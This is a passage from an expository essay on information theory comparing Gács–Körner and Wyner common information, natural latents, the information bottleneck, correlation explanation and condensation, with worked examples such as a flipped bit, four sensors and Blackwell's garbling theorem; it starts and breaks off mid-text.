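 Adding noise doesn't help much under the strict condition, which counts the noise once for each observable.

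### Two measures of common information

In the 1970s, information theorists proposed two measures of how much two variables have in common. Each corresponds to one of the two conditions that define a natural latent.

Peter Gács and János Körner looked for the largest variable that one can compute exactly from either observable. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) writes their common information as the maximum of H(f(X1)) over all functions f and g such that f(X1) = g(X2) with probability 1. The f(X1) that reaches this maximum is the largest redundant latent. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) notes that this variable always exists and is unique up to relabelling. For the flipped bit, the variable is a constant, so the Gács–Körner common information is 0.

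Aaron Wyner looked for the cheapest mediator. His common information is the smallest I(X1,X2;W) for any W that makes X1 and X2 independent. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives his formula for a bit and a copy that is wrong with probability a:

C = 1 + h(a) − 2h((1 − √(1 − 2a))/2),

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At a = 0.1, the last argument is 0.0528 and its entropy is 0.298 bits, so C = 1 + 0.469 − 0.596 = 0.873 bits.

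The best W is a hidden fair bit, and X1 and X2 are copies of it that are each wrong 5.28% of the time, independently. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) points out that this W isn't a function of X1 and X2, so seeing both bits doesn't always reveal it.

*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) explains Wyner's common information with a communication problem. A sender has one channel shared by two receivers and a private channel to each. The sender must deliver X1 to one receiver and X2 to the other, using no more bits in total than the pair contains. Wyner's common information is the smallest rate on the shared channel that allows this. For the flipped bit, the sender needs 0.873 bits on the shared channel and 0.298 on each of the two private channels, for a total of 1.469 bits, the amount the pair contains.

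The mutual information lies between the two measures, and the gaps are errors in the natural latent conditions. If K is the Gács–Körner variable, a short proof in *Efficient Coding for Multi-source Networks using Gács-Körner Common Information* (2016) shows that

I(X1;X2) = H(K) + I(X1;X2|K).

The lower gap is therefore the mediation error of K. For any exact mediator W, a similar calculation gives

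I(X1,X2;W) = I(X1;X2) + I(W;X1|X2) + I(W;X2|X1),

so the upper gap is the smallest total redundancy error, in the weaker sense, that an exact mediator can have. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states this as a test for whether Wyner's common information is close to the mutual information. In the flipped-bit example the lower gap is 0.531 bits and the upper gap is 0.342. If an exact natural latent exists, both gaps are zero, and if either gap is zero, an exact natural latent exists.

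The next table compares five latents for the flipped bit. When X1 and X2 match, the last latent copies their shared value with a 4.2% chance of error. When they differ, it is a fresh coin toss. Each redundancy column shows the sum of the errors for the two observables.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error, weaker form | Redundancy error, strict form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
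| X1 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Bottleneck summary of X1 at β = 2 | 0.124 | 0.289 | 0.896 |
| Wyner's W | 0 | 0.342 | 0.596 |
| Noisy copy of both bits | 0.063 | 0.205 | 0.860 |

Under the weaker condition, the noisy copy has a total error of about 0.27 bits. That is half the information the two bits share, so the copy is still not a good natural latent. The bottleneck summary has a larger total error, 0.41 bits, because it can depend only on X1.

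The failure depends on the amount of noise. If X2 is wrong only once in 1,000 times, taking X1 as the latent has a redundancy error of 0.011 bits, compared with the 0.989 bits that X1 and X2 share. The bottleneck starts keeping information at β = 1.004, and at β = 2 its copy of X1 is wrong about once in a million times, so the two methods agree for practical purposes. The Gács–Körner common information is still exactly 0, and would jump to 1 only if there were no noise. The definition of a natural latent includes error terms to avoid this kind of jump.

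A noisy relationship can still have a reasonable natural latent in the weaker sense. For example, two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have Wyner common information ½ log₂((1 + |ρ|)/(1 − |ρ|)) and mutual information ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)). The difference is log₂(1 + |ρ|), which never exceeds 1 bit, while the mutual information grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.99, the mutual information is 2.83 bits and the best mediator has a total redundancy error of 0.99 bits. The bias of Carol's coin followed the same pattern, with each batch leaving an error of about half a bit however large the batches were.

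The bottleneck can also help to find either kind of common information. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* proves that neither measure changes if we replace X1 by a sufficient statistic for X2, and X2 by a sufficient statistic for X1. To find what two newspapers have in common, we can therefore first run the exact bottleneck on each, with the other as the target, and safely discard details that don't help predict the other newspaper, such as the crosswords.

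### Maximising the sum of information

If any observable can serve as the target when a natural latent exists, one might try using all of them at once. Daniel C, a contributor to online discussions of natural latents, argues for this in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*. He claims that, among latents with a given entropy, the mediation and redundancy errors are both smallest when the sum

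S = I(X1;Λ) + ... + I(Xn;Λ)

is largest.

When H(Λ) is fixed, a larger S = Σᵢ I(Xi;Λ) means a smaller total strict redundancy error. Each error is H(Λ|Xi) = H(Λ) − I(Xi;Λ), so the n errors add up to nH(Λ) − S.

For mediation we need the total correlation TC, which is the sum of the entropies of the observables minus their joint entropy. With two observables it equals their mutual information. Writing X for all the observables together, the mediation error is

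TC(X|Λ) = TC(X) − S + I(X;Λ).

If Λ is a function of X, then I(X;Λ) = H(Λ), and the claim follows. We can check the formula on the ten bins for Carol's coin. Their entropy is 3.32 bits and their redundancy error is 0.44 bits, so S = 2 × 3.32 − 0.44 = 6.20 bits. The formula then gives a mediation error of 3.88 − 6.20 + 3.32 = 1.00 bits, which matches the earlier table.

The proof is incomplete for latents that contain noise of their own, because I(X;Λ) can then be smaller than H(Λ). When two such latents have the same entropy, the one with the larger sum S can also have the larger mediation error. For example, let A and B be independent fair bits, and compare the latent "A and B are both 1" with an unrelated coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. Both have an entropy of 0.811 bits. The first has S = 0.623 and a mediation error of 0.189, since learning that A and B are not both 1 makes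 them dependent. The coin has S = 0 and no mediation error.

Daniel C fixes H(Λ) at k and deals with noise by choosing a latent that is a function of X and has exactly that entropy. Such a latent doesn't always exist. The four outcomes of the flipped bit and its original can be grouped in 15 ways, but these groupings have only nine different entropies: 0, 0.286, 0.469, 0.569, 0.993, 1, 1.234, 1.369 and 1.469 bits, so no function of the two bits has an entropy of 0.5 bits. With continuous observables one can reach any entropy by choosing where to divide the range, and with many discrete outcomes one can usually get close. But even when such a latent exists, the best latent with that entropy might be noisy, so existence alone doesn't complete the proof.

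The result holds if we fix I(X;Λ), the information Λ holds about the observables, instead of the entropy of Λ. The formula for the mediation error then implies that a larger S always means a smaller error, with or without noise. A larger S also means a smaller total error for redundancy in the weaker sense. The error for each Xi is the information the other observables add about Λ once Xi is known, which is I(X;Λ) − I(Xi;Λ), and these errors sum to nI(X;Λ) − S. A latent can hold any amount of information about X from 0 to H(X), for example by reporting all of X with some probability and nothing otherwise.

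### A bottleneck with every observable as a target

The repaired result amounts to a bottleneck problem: minimise

I(X;Λ) − β[I(X1;Λ) + ... + I(Xn;Λ)].

The source is now all the observables together, and each observable is also an equally weighted target. With two observables, minimising the sum of the mediation error and the weaker redundancy errors is exactly this problem with β = 2/3.

In effect, β sets how many observables must contain a piece of information before the method keeps it. Suppose the first two newspapers also print the same weather forecast, which is independent of the lottery number and the crosswords. Each bit the latent keeps adds a penalty of 1. The reward is 3β for a bit of the lottery number, which is in all three papers, 2β for a bit of the forecast, and β for a bit of a crossword. The best latent is therefore constant for β below 1/3, the lottery number for β between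 1/3 and 1/2, the number and the forecast between 1/2 and 1, and the full contents of the three papers above 1.

These three papers have no exact natural latent. The lottery number alone doesn't mediate between them, because the first two papers also share the forecast. Adding the forecast breaks redundancy, because the third paper doesn't contain it. The bottleneck's result now also depends on which paper is the target. Compressing the first paper keeps the number and the forecast if the second is the target, but only the number if the third is.

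Adding observed variables never makes an exact natural latent easier to find. *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) extends Wyner's measure to any number of variables. This measure never falls when a variable is added, because a mediator for all the variables also mediates between any subset of them. The Gács–Körner measure never rises, because a common function must also be computable from the new variable.

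Equal weights are neutral, but the user still chooses them. If the user instead gives all the weight to the first paper, the best latent for β above 1 is the whole first paper, including its crossword.

### Correlation explanation

Machine learning researchers had already tried a version of this objective on real data. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, looked for a latent that maximises

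TC(X) − TC(X|Λ) = S − I(X;Λ).

This is the bottleneck with every observable as a target and β = 1. In the paper's own comparison with the original bottleneck, information about all the individual parts of X replaces the relevance term.

Maximising this quantity is the same as minimising the mediation error, but the quantity includes no separate penalty for failures of redundancy. For two newspapers without a forecast, a latent containing only the lottery number and one that also contains a crossword both explain all the correlation, so they score equally. Ver Steeg and Galstyan limit the number of values a latent can take, which favours the lottery number alone.

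Their follow-up, *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* (2014), gives each observable a weight αi between 0 and 1. The best encoder then satisfies

p(λ|x) = p(λ)/Z(x) · Π [p(λ|xi)/p(λ)]^αi,

where the product runs over the observables. Each observable contributes one factor, so the number of quantities to estimate grows only in proportion to the number of observables. Without this simplification, the method would be hopeless for thousands of variables. With every weight equal to 1/b, an earlier theorem by Steudel and Ay says that the objective can be positive only if at least 1 + b observables share a common ancestor in any causal graph of the data. The newspapers follow the same pattern: at a weight of 1/2, the lottery number is worth keeping because it is in three papers, but the forecast, which is in two, only breaks even.

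Ver Steeg and Galstyan applied the method to about 10,000 people's answers to a 50-question personality survey. It sorted the questions into five groups that exactly matched the "big five" traits the survey was meant to measure. None of the standard clustering methods they tried got all five right, even though the researchers gave those methods the number of groups. In DNA data from 952 people, one latent exactly picked out the people from Oceania, and others nearly matched sex and several other regions of origin.

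These results show that a method can recover categories people already use without a target that names them. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because its designers wrote several questions for each trait and so built in the redundancy that the algorithm found. The DNA result doesn't have this problem, since nobody designed human genomes to carry redundant information about where people's ancestors lived.

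The method also found redundancy that few people would care about. In a collection of newsgroup posts, three latents perfectly identified the posts of three frequent authors. These authors ended their posts with long quotations, and the repeated words created a strong correlation. Such signatures are valid redundant features, but a reader who wants to know what a post is about would discard them. Another latent detected images that users had encoded as text.

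### Two compressions at once

Friedman and colleagues took a different route to a more symmetrical bottleneck. In their framework the user draws two graphs. The first specifies which variables each new variable compresses, and the second specifies which relationships the new variables should preserve. One choice of graphs gives the symmetric bottleneck, which compresses X1 into T1 and X2 into T2 by minimising

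I(T1;X1) + I(T2;X2) − γI(T1;T2).

Each summary is the target for the other, so the two observables play the same role. If X1 and X2 have an exact natural latent Λ, both summaries equal it for every γ above 2. Each compression term is at least I(T1;T2), which is at most I(X1;X2) = H(Λ). The objective is therefore at least (2 − γ)H(Λ), and T1 = T2 = Λ reaches that bound.

Friedman and colleagues also tested this method on newsgroups, using 300 informative words as one variable and the 20 groups as the other. The method arranged the newsgroups into a hierarchy much like the one a person would draw, and matched each cluster of words to a cluster of groups. One word cluster, which included "islamic", "religious" and "peace", matched the groups about religion. Pairing words with newsgroups steered the method towards topics, though the researchers didn't specify which ones, and made it unlikely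 to pick out individual authors' signatures.

### Redundancy about a target

A method based on redundancy can still need a target. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, defines a "redundancy bottleneck" with several sources and a separate target Y. The method picks a source S at random and computes a summary Q from its contents. It maximises I(Q;Y|S), the information Q provides about the target, while limiting I(Q;S|Y), the information Q provides about which source it came from. If the limit is zero, Q can contain only information about Y that every source could have supplied.

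When the sources are the flipped bit and its original, and the target is the pair of them, the redundancy at a leak limit of zero is 0, the same as the Gács–Körner common information. It jumps to 1 bit if the two sources always match. Kolchinsky shows that allowing even a small leak, such as 0.01 bits, removes the jump. The allowed leak plays a similar role to the error terms in the definition of a natural latent.

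But the two kinds of redundancy can disagree completely. Kolchinsky also considers two independent fair bits, with the target equal to 1 if both bits are 1 and to 0 otherwise. Each bit provides 0.311 bits of information about the target, and the redundancy bottleneck counts all of it as redundant. A natural latent over the same two bits is a constant, because the bits are independent and the latent is defined without reference to the target.

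## Whether choosing the observables amounts to choosing a target

A natural latent needs no relevance variable Y, but someone still has to choose the observables. A relativist can therefore object that natural latents only replace the choice of Y with a choice of how to divide the data into observables.

Wentworth and Lorell state that Alice and Bob must divide the observables in the same way. Alice and Bob may still make different predictions about any further observables each has. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts, X1 and X2, as separate in space or time, but their proofs don't use this separation.

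With two observables, it is hard to avoid the objection that choosing the observables amounts to choosing a target. If X1 and X2 have an exact natural latent, compressing X1 with X2 as the relevance variable gives the same latent for every β above 1, so choosing X2 to go with X1 is the same as choosing the relevance variable Y.

### Four sensors

Let A, B, C and D be independent fair bits. Four sensors stand at the corners of a square, and each reads two of the bits.

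| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sensor 1: A and C | Sensor 2: A and D |
| Bottom | Sensor 3: B and C | Sensor 4: B and D |

There are three ways to pair the sensors up, and each gives a different exact natural latent.

| First observable | Second observable | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors 1 and 3 (left) | Sensors 2 and 4 (right) | A and B |
| Sensors 1 and 2 (top) | Sensors 3 and 4 (bottom) | C and D |
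| Sensors 1 and 4 (diagonal) | Sensors 2 and 3 (diagonal) | All four bits |

In the first row, the left pair reads A, B and C, and the right pair reads A, B and D. Either pair determines A and B, and C and D are independent given those two bits. The second row works the same way. In the third row, each diagonal pair reads all four bits.

The latents in the first two rows share no information, so Alice and Bob could agree on the probability of every reading and still end up with unrelated natural latents if they group the sensors differently. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which compares latents over the same observables.

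If each of the four sensors is a separate observable, there is no exact natural latent. No bit appears in all four readings, so only a constant is redundant, and a constant doesn't explain why sensors 1 and 2 agree about A. The constant's mediation error is 4 bits, because the entropies of the four readings add up to 8 bits and their joint entropy is 4 bits.

If one group is a single sensor and the other group is the remaining three, the natural latent is the single sensor's two bits, because the other three together read all four bits. The seven ways to divide the sensors into two groups therefore give seven different natural latents, and the six ways to divide them into three groups give none.

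Regrouping doesn't always matter this much. There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to split 1,000 rolls of a die into Wentworth and Lorell's two batches of 500, but every split gives the same errors and the same latent, because the order of the rolls carries no information about the die's bias.

With two dice, the natural latent again depends on how the rolls are grouped. Suppose 500 of the rolls come from a red die and 500 from a blue one, with unrelated biases. If one batch contains the red rolls and the other the blue rolls, the batches share no information and the natural latent is a constant. If each batch has 250 rolls of each colour, the approximate natural latent is the pair of biases.

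### Searching for a convenient division

Participants in online discussions of natural latents have noticed that one can keep changing how a system is divided into observables until a natural latent appears. If three newspapers all print the lottery number but only two print the weather forecast, the three papers have no exact natural latent. But if we use only the lottery column from each paper as an observable, the number is an exact natural latent.

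Redividing the items this way is sensible, and people do seem to compare objects one aspect at a time, but it would produce a shared abstraction for almost any collection. One commenter who suggested this remedy gave the example of a pile of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. A good method should find no abstraction that covers the whole pile, but a method with enough freedom to redivide the items would find one.

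In fact, complete freedom makes every summary natural. Let X be all the data and f(X) any function of it, and take as observables

X1 = f(X) and X2 = X.

Suppose the observable X1 is f(X) and the observable X2 also determines f(X). Then f(X) is redundant, because either observable determines it. It also satisfies mediation, because X1 is fixed once we know f(X) and so is independent of X2. Each of the 4,140 groupings of the three-coin record is therefore an exact natural latent for some choice of observables, just as each is the best summary for some Y. So using f(X) as an observable amounts to choosing a target.

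This trick relies on overlapping observables, and we could forbid those. The choice of coordinates is a separate freedom. Suppose two particles tend to stay close together, and their positions are jointly Gaussian with equal variances and a correlation of 0.99. The particles' approximate common location is then a reasonable natural latent in the weaker sense. Now describe the same particles by the sum and the difference of their positions, which amounts to giving their centre of mass and their separation. The covariance is

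Cov(X1 + X2, X1 − X2) = Var(X1) − Var(X2) = 0,

so these two quantities are independent and their natural latent is a constant. The new description loses nothing, and physicists use both.

Reversibly recoding X1 alone or X2 alone does not change the natural latents, because mediation and redundancy depend only on what information each observable contains. The latents change only when the new variables mix information from different observables.

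Someone must also choose which objects to include. Robert Adragna, commenting on natural latents, imagines a collection of dogs. "Dog" may be a natural latent over the whole collection, but the dogs with three legs and grey fur have a latent of their own, and so may every other subset. Ten dogs form 1,013 subsets of two or more. One reply is to prefer latents that are natural over a larger part of the world, which would favour "dog". This seems reasonable, but the definition of a natural latent doesn't include this rule for ranking latents.

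### Space and time as the divider

Defenders of natural latents usually reply that the world is already divided into observables. Physical influences pass between neighbouring places, and any agent's sensors occupy particular places at particular times. No single sensor would read a variable that blends the states of five distant patches of space. Agents may encode each patch differently, but recoding observables one at a time doesn't affect which latents are natural.

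Locality requires the observables to be the contents of different places, which rules out the worst abuses, such as choosing f(X) and X. It also favours the positions of the two particles over their centre of mass and separation, because each of those combines facts about two places.

Critics remain doubtful, partly because the centre of mass is a legitimate variable. They also point out that a series of local changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can together mix information from far apart.

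Locality also doesn't determine where the boundaries go. Of the seven ways to divide the square of sensors into two groups, it rules out only the diagonal pairing, whose groups are not connected regions. The left-right and top-bottom divisions are equally local, and so are the four that separate one corner sensor from the other three.

An agent's path through the world might determine which of them it needs. An agent that walks from left to right and predicts what it will read next from what it has read so far needs A and B, while one that does the same from top to bottom needs C and D. Two agents with the same goals can take different routes, but agents often choose a route because of their goals.

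### Requiring a latent to survive many divisions

If no single division is privileged, one could require a latent to be natural over many divisions. Under the strictest version, the same latent would have to be an exact natural latent for every division into two groups.

Requiring Λ to be a natural latent for every two-way division of the observables is equivalent to requiring the same over the individual observables. Some of these divisions separate one observable from all the rest. For these, redundancy means that each observable alone determines Λ. Mediation means that each observable is independent of all the others together given Λ, so the observables are jointly independent given Λ. Conversely, a natural latent over the individual observables stays natural however we group them.

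The strict requirement therefore leaves us with the four separate sensors again, which have no natural latent. It would also rule out the bias of a die, because one roll gives very little information about it.

A looser version has to hold only for most divisions into large groups. Suppose there are 100 copies of each of the four sensors, and each copy adds some random bits of its own. If we divide the 400 sensors into two groups at random, both groups will almost certainly contain all four shared bits. The natural latent is then A, B, C and D together, without the sensors' private noise. With this much repetition in the data, the choice of grouping hardly matters, so two agents who collected their data in haphazard batches would arrive at this latent without agreeing on the batches.

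The requirement has two drawbacks. The latent combines everything that enough sensors record, so A is no longer separate from C. What counts as "most" also depends on how we choose the divisions. Separating the red rolls from the blue ones is one of about 10²⁹⁹ equal divisions, so a random draw would practically never find it, but it is the first division a person sorting the dice would think of.

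### Information that exists only in combination

A staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when the two switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, the natural latent over the two is a constant. Yet the two positions together determine whether the light is on, which is what most people using the stairs care about. The state of the light is the xor of the switches, so neither switch reveals it alone. Information theorists call such information synergistic.

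Adding the light itself as a third observable doesn't help, because the three then have no exact natural latent. But if both switches form one observable and the light is the other, the state of the light is an exact natural latent. If the observables are instead the whole staircase now and the whole staircase a second later, and nobody touches a switch in between, the pair of switch positions is an exact natural latent. In both cases someone has to put the two switches in the same observable.

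Familiar concepts have the same problem on a larger scale. A single atom is not enough to tell that it belongs to a dog, because it could be in the same state in a cat or an elephant. A larger piece of the animal may be enough, particularly if it includes DNA. Even a large piece of a precisely engineered machine might be compatible with several activities of the whole machine.

One proposal in these discussions would require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the parts determine the latent. This condition doesn't guarantee mediation, as a standard secret-sharing method shows. Suppose S is a secret number from 0 to 4, R is a random number in the same range, and three people receive the remainders of S + R, S + 2R and S + 3R after division by 5. Any two of the three can work out S, while one person alone learns nothing about it. But once everyone knows S, each person's number determines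 R and therefore the other two numbers, so S explains none of the dependence between them.

### Agents who disagree slightly about the probabilities

The theorem behind Alice's guarantee assumes that she and Bob agree on the division and give the same probabilities to the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows what can happen if their probabilities differ.

X1 is a million random bits that enter a communication channel, and X2 is the million bits that come out. If the channel works, X2 = X1. If it is broken, X2 is random and independent of X1. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

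Alice expects the input and output to match. Bob gives each matching pair about 2⁵⁰ times less probability than she does, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits. The divergence in the other direction is also about 50 bits, and both are small compared with the million bits that pass through the channel.

For Alice, X1 is an excellent natural latent. It mediates exactly, and X2 reveals it unless the channel is broken, so the redundancy error is about 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or less than a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is just as good. It is exactly redundant, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit. Alice's latent contains a million bits about the data, while Bob's contains none, so a small divergence between two agents' distributions doesn't ensure that their natural latents are similar.

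The example requires Alice and Bob to disagree quite strongly. If each gave the other's view a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, their distributions would diverge by only about 10 bits, but a constant would leave Bob with a mediation error of about 977 bits. For a channel of this size, the error falls below 1 bit only when the divergence reaches about 20 bits.

The bottleneck is no more stable than the natural latent. When X2 is the relevance variable and β = 2, the best summary of X1 keeps nearly the whole message for Alice but is a constant for Bob.

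Commenters on the essay asked whether this instability is a fault. A short paper with a decisive experiment can persuade scientists to replace one theory of the brain with another, and their concepts then change too. Alice and Bob have opposite views of the channel, so perhaps they should use different concepts. If the channel stays in the same condition, their disagreement also wouldn't last, because a single transmission would practically settle which of them is right.

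*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers a different measure of closeness and a more careful choice of latent. One can build a latent by resampling, which means replacing each observable with a random draw from its distribution given the others. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ in information content by about a million bits. But the two agents nearly agree on what each value of the latent implies about the data, to within about 100 bits on average. An addition made a month later extends this to a general bound that grows with the number of observables.

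An even simpler repair in this example is to set the latent to the message if X1 and X2 match, and to the word "broken" if they don't. Mediation holds almost exactly. Someone who sees only X1 or only X2 knows what the message would be if the channel works, and is unsure only whether it does. That uncertainty is never more than 1 bit, and for both Alice and Bob it is less than a trillionth of a bit. They can therefore use the same latent, although Alice expects it to hold a message and Bob expects it to read "broken".

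A companion essay, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), gives a more general result of this kind. If a latent is approximately natural over a weighted mixture of several distributions, and remains so when the weights change, it is approximately natural over each of them. X1 and the constant both fail this test, because at equal weights each has an error of about half a million bits. The theorem came from asking what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same property, when one is a latent over parts of a marker and the other over parts of a car.

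### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (*Condensation: a theory of concepts*, 2025) avoids choosing a grouping by labelling each latent with the set of observables it helps to describe. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), contrasts it with Shannon's theory, which is about cases where one must encode all the information. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski compares the labels to a library's card catalogue, which shows which books to fetch for a particular purpose.

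The latents whose labels include an observable must together determine that observable. Eisenstat scores the model on every set of observables. The score is the total entropy of the latents whose labels include at least one member of the set, with each latent's entropy conditional on the latents whose labels strictly contain its own. These latents determine the observables in the set, so the score can't be lower than the set's joint entropy. The condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set.

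The four separate sensors have no natural latent, but they do have a perfect condensation:

| Latent | Label |
|---|---|
| A | Sensors 1 and 2 |
| B | Sensors 3 and 4 |
| C | Sensors 1 and 3 |
| D | Sensors 2 and 4 |

Sensor 1, for example, needs A and C, which have 2 bits of entropy, the same as its reading. Sensors 1 and 2 together need A, C and D, which have 3 bits, the same as their joint reading. The entropies also match for the other sets.

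This one model also contains the natural latent for every two-way division. That natural latent consists of all the latents whose labels include sensors from both groups. For left against right, these are A and B; for top against bottom, C and D; and for the diagonals, all four.

The same procedure works for any perfect condensation. Because the scores are as low as possible, each group of observables determines every latent that helps to describe it, so both groups determine the latents they share. The minimal scores also mean that the two groups' remaining latents are independent given the shared ones. The shared latents are therefore both redundant and a mediator. Alice and Bob can group the sensors differently and still find each other's natural latents in the same model.

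Eisenstat proves a uniqueness theorem for perfect condensations. For any label, the latent that has it can be bundled with all the latents whose labels contain it. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same observables, each agent's bundle is a function of the other's. In the sensor example, no latent has a larger label than A's, so every perfect condensation must attach A, up to relabelling, to sensors 1 and 2.

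*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) summarises the paper's claim roughly as follows: some data has a right set of concepts, and any two agents who carve the data up well enough will agree on it. This leaves open whether the data can be carved up well. In a perfect condensation, any one observable must determine every latent that helps to describe it. The bias of a die fails this test. The staircase light has no perfect condensation either. Any two of its three variables (the two switches and the light) are independent, so no two can share a latent, and three separate latents would take 3 bits to describe a system that contains only 2 bits of information.

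The approximate version of the theorem in Eisenstat's paper bounds how much uncertainty remains about one agent's bundle given a bundle from the other agent. The second bundle is slightly larger because information can leak into neighbouring latents. His follow-up, *Research directions in condensation* (2026), uses this version to study "almost perfect" condensations, in which recovering a latent may take several observables instead of one. For example, suppose some biased dice are drawn from a bag and each observable is the sum of two rolls, each from a different die. Recovering a die's bias then takes several sums that involve that die.

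If the labels of different latents also differ by enough observables, Eisenstat expects the latents of two such condensations to match one to one. Without that separation, a small set of latents in one model should determine each latent in the other. He describes these consequences informally, without full statements or proofs.

Eisenstat also acknowledges how artificial the examples are. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall shape and another the details of a branch. If the scales don't differ much, recovering the tree's shape requires looking at the branch, so the latents are hard to separate. A random walk has a similar problem. Its position at a few chosen times makes a good set of latents, but two agents may choose different times, so that each latent in one model corresponds to a few in the other. He would like to know whether the theorem can relate different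 ways of coarse-graining the Ising model near its critical temperature.

Some choices also remain, such as deciding when there are enough observables to recover a latent. Counting them is a poor way to decide, because a hundred colour measurements from one corner of an object reveal less about its shape than a hundred scattered over it. Eisenstat suggests letting the user specify what counts as enough, but says it would be more satisfying if the data nearly determined this too.

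Condensation removes the need to group the four sensors, but it still takes the individual sensors as an input and doesn't explain why these four are used. Demski notes that condensation, like natural latents, assumes that agents already agree on some "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments.

### How much a division commits an agent to

Choosing how to group a given set of sensors offers far fewer options than choosing Y. The four bits have 16 possible outcomes, which can be grouped in 10,480,142,147 ways, and each grouping is the best summary for some Y. Dividing the sensors into two groups can produce at most seven latents.

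Dividing the sensors into left and right, like choosing a buffer around a block of spins, doesn't require knowing which feature to keep. Someone can do it without having heard of A or B, and the readings then determine that the two sides share A and B. An agent who wants A and an agent who wants B can use the same division, and each will find the bit they want in the resulting natural latent.

But someone using the bottleneck could take the left sensors as the source and the right sensors as the target, and would also get A and B, while committing to no more than someone using natural latents. The methods differ when the choice is poor. The bottleneck gives a summary for any source and target, whereas the natural latent conditions can fail, as they do for four separate sensors. This failure shows the user that the observables don't support a latent that every agent could rely on. The check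 is incomplete, because the left-right and top-bottom divisions both pass it and have latents with nothing in common.

Choosing how to divide the data into observables is a weaker commitment than choosing a target only if something other than the desired latent determines the division. For example, the division can follow from where the sensors are, or from the fact that three newspapers are separate objects. A person who cuts out the lottery columns because they want the lottery number has chosen a target, even though the definition they then apply has no relevance variable Y.

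## Whether agents with different goals keep the same information

The engineers in the three-coin example had unrelated goals. Agents who live in the same world may have more closely related goals, in which case the bottleneck's dependence on Y would matter little.

### Summaries that are better for everyone

In the most demanding version of this idea, one summary has to be at least as good as another for every possible goal. Let T and T′ be two summaries of X. An agent sees one of them, chooses an action a, and receives a payoff u(x,a) that depends on the action and on the true value of X. T′ is a garbling of T if someone who has T can produce T′ without looking at X again:

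p(t′|x) = Σ p(t′|t) p(t|x),

where the sum runs over the values of T. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that T is at least as good as T′ for every payoff function u if and only if T′ is a garbling of T.

*Natural Abstraction* gives a short proof. If T′ is a garbling of T, an agent who has T can generate T′ and then act as it would have with T′. For the converse, suppose T′ is not a garbling of T, and let the available actions be the possible values of T′. Only an agent who has T′ can follow the rule "report T′". The rules that T allows form a convex set, so a plane separates them from "report T′". The coefficients of that plane, adjusted for the probability of each state, define a payoff function under which an agent with T′ does strictly better than one with T.

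Suppose Dana reports a coin flip incorrectly 10% of the time and Eli does so 20% of the time. Randomly reversing one in eight of Dana's reports would make them as unreliable as Eli's, so everyone should prefer to hear from Dana, whatever they need the result for.

Fay always recognises heads but mistakes tails for heads 30% of the time. Her reports contain 0.493 bits about the coin, compared with 0.531 bits in Dana's. But Fay is never wrong when she reports tails, so someone who will act only when certain the coin landed tails needs Fay. Someone who bets on heads only when at least 80% confident needs Dana, because Dana's reports of heads are right 90% of the time and Fay's only 77%. Neither witness's reports are a garbling of the other's, so by Blackwell's theorem neither witness is the better choice for every decision.

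In most pairs of summaries, as with Dana's and Fay's, neither is a garbling of the other. For summaries that sort the values of X into groups, T′ is a garbling of T exactly when the groups of T refine those of T′. The 4,140 groupings of the three-coin record make 8,567,730 pairs, and one grouping refines the other in 163,754 of them, less than 2%. Two different groupings with the same number of groups never refine each other. So if all agents have room for the same number of codewords, the theorem gives no reason for them to choose the same grouping.

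The number of bits doesn't determine which information an agent should keep either. A and B together hold 2 bits and C holds only 1, but an agent who wants to know C should keep C. Every mediator determines the natural latent, so the mediator is at least as useful as the natural latent for every goal. The guarantee for natural latents is therefore a ranking in Blackwell's sense.

### Room for one bit

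Blackwell's condition is hard to meet because a single unusual goal can break it. A narrower range of goals can produce much more agreement.

Let A and B be independent fair bits. An agent earns w for guessing A correctly and 1 − w for guessing B correctly, where w is between 0 and 1 and differs from agent to agent. The agent sees both bits but can remember only one before it has to guess. If it keeps A, it always guesses A correctly and guesses B correctly half the time, so it earns

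w + (1 − w)/2 = (1 + w)/2

on average. If it keeps B, it earns 1 − w/2. The difference is w − ½, so every agent with w above one half keeps A and every agent with w below one half keeps B.

Agents with w = 0.51 and w = 0.99 have quite different goals, but both keep A. An agent with w = 0.49 keeps B, even though its goal is almost the same as that of the agent with w = 0.51. For these two agents, the choice of bit has little effect on earnings. If the agent with w = 0.51 had to keep B, its average earnings would fall only from 0.755 to 0.745.

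If there is room for two bits, every agent can keep both and score 1, so the agents no longer disagree about what to keep. Keeping B neither helps nor hurts an agent that doesn't value it.

In the bottleneck method memory has a price instead of a fixed limit. We can represent an agent's goal by a relevance variable Y that shows A with probability w and B otherwise, labelled so that the agent knows which bit it shows. The objective is then

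I(X;T) − β[w I(T;A) + (1 − w) I(T;B)].

The bits are independent, so the agent keeps A if βw is above 1 and keeps B if β(1 − w) is above 1. The next table shows what a population of agents would keep if their values of w were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| β | Keep only A | Keep only B | Keep both | Keep neither |
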